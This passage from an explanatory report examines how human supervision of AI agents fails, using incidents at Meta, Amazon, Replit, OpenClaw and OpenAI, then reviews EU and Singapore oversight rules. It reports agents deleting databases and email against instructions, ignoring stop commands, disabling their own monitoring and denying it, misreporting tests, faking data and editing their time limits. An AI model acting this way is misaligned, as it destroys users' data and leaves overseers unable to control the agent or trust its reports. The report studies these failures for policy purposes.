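Another dispute about Muse is over whether the user gave permission at all. Jason Aten, a columnist at Inc., found that the agent's Mac app had copied his text messages, although he believed he had explicitly denied it access. Meta replied that users have to turn this feature on. Aten is certain he didn't, but argues that even if he did without realising, a product shouldn't surprise people like this. In October, Apple announced new controls for its Mac software because agents can get broad access without users fully understanding it, but did not name any company.

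Permissions were also central to an incident at Amazon, but the evidence is weaker. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption to a customer system the previous December. Engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to the Reuters summary in The Standard. Amazon has not published its internal report on the cause. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that the Financial Times relied on four unnamed people. One said the engineers had let the agent fix a problem "without intervention" and called such outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

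Amazon published a rebuttal blaming user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", rather than AI. It said the interruption affected one service, used to track cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the problem. It added that the same misconfiguration could cause problems with any developer tool or with manual work. The Financial Times story, *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, also reports Amazon's explanation that Kiro requests authorisation by default but that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

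The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Excessive permissions explain why Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it chose such a drastic repair. An engineer with the same permissions could have done the same damage, but might well have tried something smaller first. It is also unclear whether Kiro asked anyone before it acted. If the engineers had turned off its requests for approval, they removed the supervision themselves, and this is the weakest of the five cases as evidence that supervision fails.

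### Instructions that nothing enforced

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's agent, which creates software from users' descriptions. He had declared a code freeze and directed in writing that there be "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. On the ninth day of the project, he found that the agent had deleted his live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

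The freeze existed only as text that the model received. No software checked the agent's actions against it, as an approval prompt would have. Lemkin's team writes on the website of his company, SaaStr, that enforcing a freeze was impossible on Replit. The agent's permissions were also too broad, because the test and live versions of the application shared one database and the agent could reach customer data while experimenting. The team hadn't realised this. Lemkin learned of the deletion only after it had happened.

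Lemkin kept using the product. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he tried to impose another freeze on July 20 and that the agent broke it within seconds. He said he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, evidently without effect, although accounts differ on whether he was warning it against changing the code or inventing data.

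Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. Replit began giving each application separate test and live databases, and announced a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything. Separating the databases is the stronger remedy because it works even if the model does not follow an instruction. According to SaaStr's account, separate databases would have prevented the deletion, but a planning mode still wouldn't enforce a freeze on an agent with permission to make changes.

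Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, as The Stack points out, so outsiders can't tell whether some later request seemed to lift the freeze. The Stack also doubts that "production" is the right word for a project only days old. The agent's explanation, that it "panicked" when a database search came back empty, is poor evidence because the model wrote it after the fact, when Lemkin asked. Passi and Singh's warning about such accounts applies here.

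In a smaller failure of this kind during Robb's day with Muse, it appeared to suggest that he would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set for another item. Meta acknowledged this as an error. A minimum price is among the easiest instructions to enforce, because ordinary software can check each offer against it before the offer goes out.

Robb's response to the visit also relied on an instruction. He told Muse not to agree to a pickup without checking with him, and it promised not to. TechRadar's *'You gotta never do that again'* quotes the exchange. Withdrawing the "always" permission would have been more dependable than a promise. Robb later disconnected Muse from most of his apps.

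### A stop command that had no effect

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's AI laboratory, was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on her own email. It had handled a small test inbox well for weeks and gained her trust, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. In February 2026 she gave it her real inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting emails anyway.

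Yue described the likely cause on X, and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reproduces her posts. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses a long record to fit the amount of text a model can process. She wrote that the agent lost her original instruction during compaction. A permission setting that let the agent read mail but not delete it would have survived, because the mail service would have enforced it. The explanation isn't complete, since Yue had already removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files and said she didn't know whether she had missed one.

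Yue noticed what was happening in time to save at least some of her mail. She sent several messages from her phone telling the agent to stop, but it kept going until she ran to the computer hosting it and ended the program. It has not been established why the messages failed. Some agents hold a new message until the current stretch of work is over. Others pass it to the model immediately, but as more text, which the model may not follow. Ending the program works in either case because it shuts down the software that carries out the model's requests.

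In Passi and Singh's terms, she could observe the agent but not intervene in time. She knew far more about AI than most users do, but she still couldn't stop the agent from her phone. A user away from home could only have watched the deletions continue.

If Yue is right about the cause, her weeks of testing could not have revealed the problem, because a small inbox never produces a record long enough to condense. The tests justified trusting the agent only with small inboxes. People who sensibly try an agent on something unimportant first may have the same problem if the larger task differs in a way they don't know about. They can at least test the stop command before they hand over anything valuable.

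### Reports that were untrue

After Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's database, it told him that he couldn't restore it because all earlier versions had been destroyed. Lemkin tried the restore function anyway and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he would have lost the data permanently.

The agent's statement that a restore would not work is at least as likely to have come from ignorance as from deception, which is what SaaStr's account calls it. Masad said that the agent lacked access to the right internal documents, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. Lemkin could have found the correct answer in Replit's introductory guide, which stated that a restore also reverses changes to the database. He later told Fortune (2025) that knowing more about AI wouldn't have prevented the deletion, but that he would have challenged what the agent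 told him about it. An overseer without technical training can realistically do this, because trying a restore button that an agent has called useless takes no programming skill.

Before Lemkin found the deletion, he had already complained that the agent was inventing data and misreporting test results to cover up faults in the program. Huang writes that the agent fabricated 4,000 user records to hide the deletion, but The Register lists those records as a separate error.

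On October 20, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two agents its staff used for programming had weakened the systems it uses to detect misbehaving agents. One had earlier been told not to send messages and treated this as a reason to suppress alerts to the security team. The other removed the monitoring from a program while changing the program to match another project, then told the programmer that it hadn't. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards but interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken them.

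Robb had granted a permission without realising how far it went. In the OpenAI cases, nobody had granted permission, and the agents inferred it from instructions about something else. Clearer permission screens would not help with that. The denial also meant that the programmer could not find out by asking, which would have been the simplest way.

OpenAI says the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, which roughly means trying too hard to finish a task. It is also considering whether its models have a specific tendency to evade monitoring, and is developing tests for this, but admits that it has no "satisfying explanation" yet. Which explanation is right matters a great deal for predicting what future models will do, but less for the immediate remedy. Under either explanation, the agent was able to change the monitor, and OpenAI says it is making that harder. The Korea Times' *OpenAI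 says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that the company had also seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off. A separate check that the monitor is running therefore seems worthwhile, whatever the agents' reasons.

### Why these cases can't show how often supervision fails

Yue's experience is enough to show that agents don't always stop when their users tell them to. How common such failures are can't be inferred from reported incidents alone, because the number of reports depends not only on how often supervision fails but also on how often people use agents and how likely each failure is to become public.

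Suppose people give an agent a million tasks and the public hears about one failure. There may have been 10 failures, each with a 1 in 10 chance of becoming known, or 10,000 failures, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance. The public reports would look the same. Millions of people have set up Muse accounts, and the story of one seller in Toronto is almost no evidence of how many of them misunderstood a permission.

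News coverage favours failures that make a good story, and Yue, Robb and Lemkin all had followers and a reason to write about what went wrong. Fortune (2026) reported that Yue's post had close to 10 million views and made her the most talked-about person at Meta for a day. It surely attracted much of that attention because an expert on controlling AI had lost control of her inbox. Robb makes videos about technology and described himself as "like a guinea pig". Lemkin was posting daily updates about his project to an audience of software entrepreneurs.

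Public attention also affects which failures get explained. Singleton got involved after Robb's posts had spread widely, and only the joint review of the records showed that the "always" permission was the cause. A user with 50 followers might not have gotten such a review, and might still believe that Muse had ignored its settings. Errors that nobody notices, such as a wrong but plausible hotel booking, don't reach the press.

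Companies' disclosures are selective in a different way. The Amazon case became public because employees spoke to a newspaper. OpenAI published its monitoring cases itself, under a voluntary framework it had introduced in September. Forlini (2026) reports in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that OpenAI called its earlier disclosures "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", and that researchers and journalists had sometimes reported incidents first. The industry has no common disclosure standard. A company with many published incidents may simply be more open than its competitors, and comparing totals would penalise it for that.

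The totals are also hard to interpret because one published incident can cover many events. In one of the first six incidents that OpenAI disclosed under the framework, a model left notes telling itself not to be subservient, which happened 27 times during a training run. Another, in which a model left itself notes about concealing mistakes, happened "many" times.

Public databases collect such cases, but their entries can be unreliable about how much harm an agent caused. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says that Yue lost hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent "attempted" to delete emails, while Axios describes deleted files on her Mac. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to permanent data loss, although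 Lemkin recovered his data.

Articles about an incident often share a source, so a long list of them is weaker evidence than it appears. Most early coverage of the Robb incident relied on the same screenshots, and many reports on Amazon repeat the Financial Times. The AI Incident Database usefully lists those reports alongside Amazon's reply, but there are still only two accounts, one from anonymous employees and one from a company defending its product.

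The bias that matters most for oversight is that cases are rarely reported when supervision works, for example when a user sees the wrong address in a prompt and refuses. The incidents in this section therefore can't show which kind of supervision fails most often, or whether people would be safer with fewer prompts or more. To estimate a failure rate, a company would have to record failures by a fixed rule, including those its users caught, and publish the number of tasks its agents carried out.

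## What rules and guidance require of supervision

Lawmakers and regulators have started to set out how people should supervise AI. Their texts show what companies will have to do and document, but not whether supervising this way catches more mistakes. Four texts from the European Union and Singapore bear directly on agents, but so far none imposes a binding oversight duty on makers of consumer agents.

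| Text | Who has the duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Law, but applies from December 2027 at the earliest |
| EU Digital Fairness Act, Article 26 | Businesses that offer consumers software that makes contracts for them | Proposal |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Organisations that deploy agents | Guidance |
| Singapore's guidelines on AI risk in finance | Financial institutions | Issued, in force from October 2027 |

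### What EU law expects an overseer to be able to do

Article 14 covers human oversight of AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the wording as amended in July 2026. Providers, the companies that develop a system and put it on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A provider can build them into the product or specify them for the deployer, usually the organisation that uses the system, to carry out.

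The article lists five abilities that the system must give its overseer "as appropriate and proportionate". A general-purpose agent makes all five difficult.

| The overseer must be able to | Difficulty with a general-purpose agent |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it and detect malfunctions | Its tasks are open-ended, so nobody can list all the ways it may fail |
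| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much | Knowing about automation bias doesn't tell a user which of 50 prompts deserves a closer look |
| Interpret its output correctly | The agent's report of its own work may be wrong |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output | Nobody can unsend an email, and only the hotel can give back a cancelled room |
| Interrupt it with a stop button or similar, so that it halts in a safe state | In the middle of a task there may be no safe state |

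The last requirement suits a machine that has a safe position to stop in. Suppose a traveller asks an agent to switch hotels and presses "stop" after it has cancelled the old room but before it has booked the new one. The agent halts as the law requires, but the traveller has no room. However good the stop button was, the agent would be safe to stop only if it booked the new room before cancelling the old one.

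The article is also better suited to systems that give advice than to systems that act. Its clause on automation bias specifically mentions systems that give people information or recommendations for their own decisions. An agent's user often makes no decision and accepts the agent's choice by not stepping in.

Article 14 sets no standard for how many errors an overseer should catch. A provider could therefore document a working stop button and a clear warning about over-reliance even if most users approved dangerous commands, as the testers hired by Anthropic did. Mitchell and colleagues similarly criticize governance frameworks in general for setting out what overseers must be able to do while barely addressing whether they can realistically do it at each decision point.

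The law does prescribe a procedure for one type of system, remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. At least two competent people must each verify a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. Two reviewers are a safeguard if they make different mistakes, but they would help less with an agent's work if both relied on the same misleading summary.

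### Which agents Article 14 covers, and when

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties by 12 to 16 months, partly because technical standards were late. The duties will apply to listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, from December 2, 2027, and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2, 2028. A system already on the market by the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 regardless. Companies update their agents frequently, so whether the rules cover existing agents will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

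The same law weakened the duty on AI literacy, which affects how much overseers know. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI had a sufficient level of literacy, but now they only have to take measures to support its development. The law also includes "Agentic AI" in a list of technology codes for the bodies that will assess high-risk systems. The code adds no oversight requirement, but it suggests that legislators expect agents to come up for assessment.

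The same agent may be able to cancel a hotel room, which is not a high-risk use, and shortlist job applicants, which is. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), whether such an agent is high-risk would depend largely on how its provider describes it. If the provider presents it as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, it would count as high-risk, especially where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. Forbidding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising contradicts this.

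On this reading, a personal agent sold as able to handle anything could come under Article 14 even for a traveller who uses it only to book hotels. Its maker could avoid this by clearly excluding recruitment, credit decisions and the other listed uses in all its materials. Adding an approval prompt would not help, since human involvement does not affect the classification, as the law firm Arthur Cox points out. The guidelines are a draft, though, and would not be binding even in final form. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

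The AI Act's oversight rules fit worst when the overseer is a consumer. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that someone using AI for purely personal purposes is not a "deployer" and has none of a deployer's duties. It is sensible to spare consumers duties such as keeping compliance records. But the Act also relies on deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, so nobody has that duty when the use is purely personal.

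The provider must still design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it. However, the five abilities are for people "to whom human oversight is assigned" in a system supplied to a deployer. It is unclear how this applies when there is no deployer and nobody has been assigned oversight. The Commission must issue guidelines on applying Article 14 and the related requirements, and these guidelines could answer the question.

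### A proposed right to choose which purchases to confirm

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a consumer protection proposal presented on November 11, would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The law firm William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains what Article 26 of the proposal would mean for software that makes contracts on a consumer's behalf.

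When consumers first use such an agent, they would have to choose expressly whether to confirm every contract, only some, or none, and they could change this choice at any time. Those who want to confirm only some contracts would set the criteria, such as a maximum price. Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) also lists a time limit as a possible criterion. Before a consumer confirms a contract, the agent would have to show them the key information about it.

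This would stop companies from choosing full autonomy for their customers by default, but people would have to set the rules before seeing what the agent does with them. In Yan's experiment, people who wrote their own permission rules blocked fewer unrequested actions than people who judged each action separately. A price limit can also fail to prevent duplicate bookings. With a limit of €200 per contract, an agent could book the same €150 room twice without asking. The choice concerns contracts that the agent proposes, so it may not cover a later cancellation.

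The rule on conflicts of interest looks stronger. If the agent's provider receives a payment for proposing a contract, or has any other conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent must disclose this and ask for confirmation, whatever the consumer chose earlier. William Fry observes that an agent funded by subscriptions could buy things on its own, while one funded by commissions would have to ask each time. This means more prompts, but each would tell consumers something they could hardly find out themselves. Regulators could also check compliance against payment records, without having to judge how attentively anyone read a prompt. However, a shop's own assistant might never be allowed to buy from the shop's catalogue without asking.

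Under the proposal, national law would still determine who bears the loss when an agent misreads an instruction. The ban on manipulative design covers interfaces that deceive consumers but does not mention merchants who deceive the agent, for example by hiding instructions on a product page. Article 26 does not apply to financial services. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on a text, which would apply 12 months after it enters into force.

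The proposal treats an agent's act as the consumer's own. A US appeals court took a comparable view in August 2026, when it lifted a preliminary injunction Amazon had won against Comet, a shopping agent made by Perplexity. The court held, on the evidence before it, that the user who directs the agent is the one who accesses Amazon's systems under the US law on computer fraud. The ruling protects users' freedom to shop through an agent, but it does not settle who pays when the agent buys the wrong thing.

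If the law treats an agent's act as the user's, clicking "allow" may also count against the user. Passi and Singh warn that users can become "moral crumple zones", people who are better placed to absorb the blame for a failure than to prevent it. Matt Robb's experience with Muse comes close to this. Clicking "allow always" established that Robb had given permission, but not whether a reasonable person would have understood what it allowed.

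### Singapore's guidance for organisations

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which both regulates and promotes the country's digital industry, published a framework for agentic AI in January 2026. Computer Weekly describes the framework as a guide for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them.

*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement from the digital ministry (MDDI), says that more capable agents make automation bias worse. In the framework, IMDA therefore recommends that organisations define checkpoints where a person must give approval, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regularly audit whether the oversight still works.

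The framework also calls for more human involvement in more complex tasks, according to the law firm CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*. In practice, people may be doing the opposite. In Anthropic's data on its customers' agents, humans were involved in a smaller share of tool calls on complex tasks than on simple ones. People may have good reasons for this, since a complex task can include hundreds of trivial steps, but an organisation that follows the guidance can't assume that its staff will get more involved in complex tasks unprompted.

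The most useful idea in the framework is to audit the oversight itself, because an approval rate can't show whether reviewers are paying attention. One way is to plant harmless test requests that a careful reviewer should refuse, as Anthropic did with its testers. To estimate a catch rate of around 80% to within 10 percentage points, an organisation would need about 60 planted requests. If it planted one in every 100 prompts, to avoid putting reviewers on their guard, it would need about 6,000 prompts. A bank could collect these across a department in a few weeks, though it would learn little about any one reviewer, and a household could never run such an audit.

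Banks will have firmer rules to follow. On October 7, 2026, Singapore's central bank and financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued guidelines on managing AI risk. They apply to all financial institutions and cover AI agents, and their requirements on oversight and risk management take effect a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The November 2025 draft included human oversight among several controls over an AI system's whole life, along with testing, cybersecurity and checks on outside suppliers, according to Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026). MAS expected institutions to apply these controls in proportion to the risk.

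MAS has also worked with banks and financial technology companies on safeguards that operate while an agent is running. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes the resulting framework, SAFR, which the industry developed. The participants know how payments go wrong, but they also want to use agents, so they have an interest in safeguards that still allow agents to be used.

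Finance suits this kind of rule because a bank can train its reviewers, give them time and keep records for an inspector. The guidelines would do less for a customer whose own agent pays a bill from their account. The bank has duties, but the company behind the agent may not be a financial institution.

### Approve each consequential action, or be able to intervene?

IMDA's checkpoints reflect the widely held view that a person should approve an agent's consequential actions. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's agent mode in 2025, it told users "you're always in control" because ChatGPT would ask before such actions and they could interrupt it at any time. Passi and Singh object that this makes users responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. The promise also benefits OpenAI, which can reassure customers without having to show that users notice the agent's mistakes.

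A required prompt takes little work for the developer to add, but it takes up the user's time and attention. An inspector can easily check that the prompt appears, but not that anyone reads it. The rule also needs a list of consequential actions, and the lists that companies publish omit some actions that matter to consumers, such as cancelling a reservation.

The case for the rule is stronger if it covers only irreversible actions. These were so rare in Anthropic's sample of tool calls that people might take the prompts seriously. Nobody has shown that they would, though, and even with few prompts, people might still approve the occasional dangerous action. A product would also have to identify irreversible actions in advance, which isn't always possible.

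In its February 2026 usage study, Anthropic argued against requiring people to approve every action an agent takes, because it expects this to create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It would rather regulators ask whether people are in a position to monitor an agent effectively and intervene when it matters, without prescribing how they do so.

Leaving the form of oversight open serves Anthropic, which sells agents and has built an automatic reviewer to replace most approval prompts. Anthropic also produced the best evidence for this position, an experiment in which its reviewer blocked far more of the dangerous commands than human testers refused. The result is a good argument against relying on prompts alone, but a weaker one for leaving the form open, because a company could then describe almost any product as giving its users the ability to intervene.

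Compliance with such a rule would be hard to check from a product description, but a regulator could test the product, much as safety agencies crash-test cars. It could measure how many planted errors ordinary users or the automatic reviewer stop, how long users take to halt the agent from a phone, and how much the agent changes before it halts. OpenClaw, which kept deleting Summer Yue's email after she told it to stop, would have failed the test of how quickly users can halt it. Developers would have to pay for these trials and repeat them after major updates. Without the trials, a flexible rule leaves consumers to work out alone what monitoring a given product requires.

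### Duties to support the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues want developers and deployers to take on much of the work that now falls to users. Developers would add friction where a person needs to stop and think, and build interfaces that help people regain situation awareness during and after a task. Deployers would teach staff to recognise signs of fatigue, rotate overseers before their attention fails, and make sure people keep practising the skills they need to judge the work.

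They criticise companies' current guidance. They say Anthropic's framework emphasises giving instructions at the start and having the agent return to the user when it needs help, while Salesforce and Amazon Web Services describe roles for people in the loop but not how people behave after hours of supervising. There is some support for the criticism of Anthropic's framework, since agents seldom asked about missing instructions in tests.

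Passi and Singh similarly recommend that builders help users trace a result to the steps that produced it, provide practical controls and advice for setting limits beforehand, and choose what to display according to the task and the user. Such limits need to be set where the agent cannot change them. When the company Sakana AI tested a system for automating research in 2024, some experiments ran too long, and the system tried to edit the code that set the time limit instead of making the experiments faster.

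They recommend that deployers assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to act on what they find. They also want deployers to insist on access to incident records, an independent review and a clear procedure for reporting failures, and to maintain oversight at several levels as an agent's work spreads through an organisation.

Samir Passi co-wrote both sets of proposals, so the agreement between them is not independent support. Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh work at Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models and makes tools for building agents. Passi and Singh's institute, Data & Society, doesn't sell agents, but researchers like Passi and Singh would benefit from better access to records.

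Companies would bear most of the burden of these proposals, in both design work and staff hours. An inspector can easily verify some duties, for example by looking at a rota or asking whether an overseer has the authority to halt a project. Experiments are needed to tell whether an interface restores anyone's awareness, and the results so far give reason for caution. The redesigned trace that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested met several of these aims, yet people did not find more errors with it and were more confident when they missed one. A duty to provide better displays should therefore include testing them on people.

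In a household, there is no one to carry out half of the programme. Nobody can rotate the traveller or schedule an afternoon for them without the agent. The developer could take over some of a deployer's duties, and the right to an incident review seems the easiest to transfer because the developer already has the records. A general right to a review like the one Robb got would also help users who have no public following, and it would show the developer which of its permissions people misunderstand.

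### Ruling out full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues took a stricter position in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They argued that the risks to people grow as people hand over more control. They opposed building fully autonomous agents, roughly those that can write and run their own code beyond any limits people have set. They preferred agents over which people keep some control, because these offer much of the benefit at less risk.

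If fully autonomous systems were banned, developers would bear the direct cost because they could not sell them. Users would lose any benefits of full autonomy, which might matter most where no competent person is available to supervise. But a ban would protect consumers without requiring their attention, unlike rules that depend on a prompt.

The difficulty is deciding which products the rule would cover. Most agents on sale have a stop button, a sandbox or a permission setting, so their makers could say that people keep some control. But many Claude Code sessions have run with permission checks bypassed. An inspector who examined only the product would conclude that the agent was under human control, but might not after examining those sessions. To have much effect, the rule would have to cover which controls users can switch off as well as which ones developers build in. Users would then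 be unable to remove some limits, which many programmers would resent. They might accept this more readily for a few actions, such as deleting a live database, than for every command.
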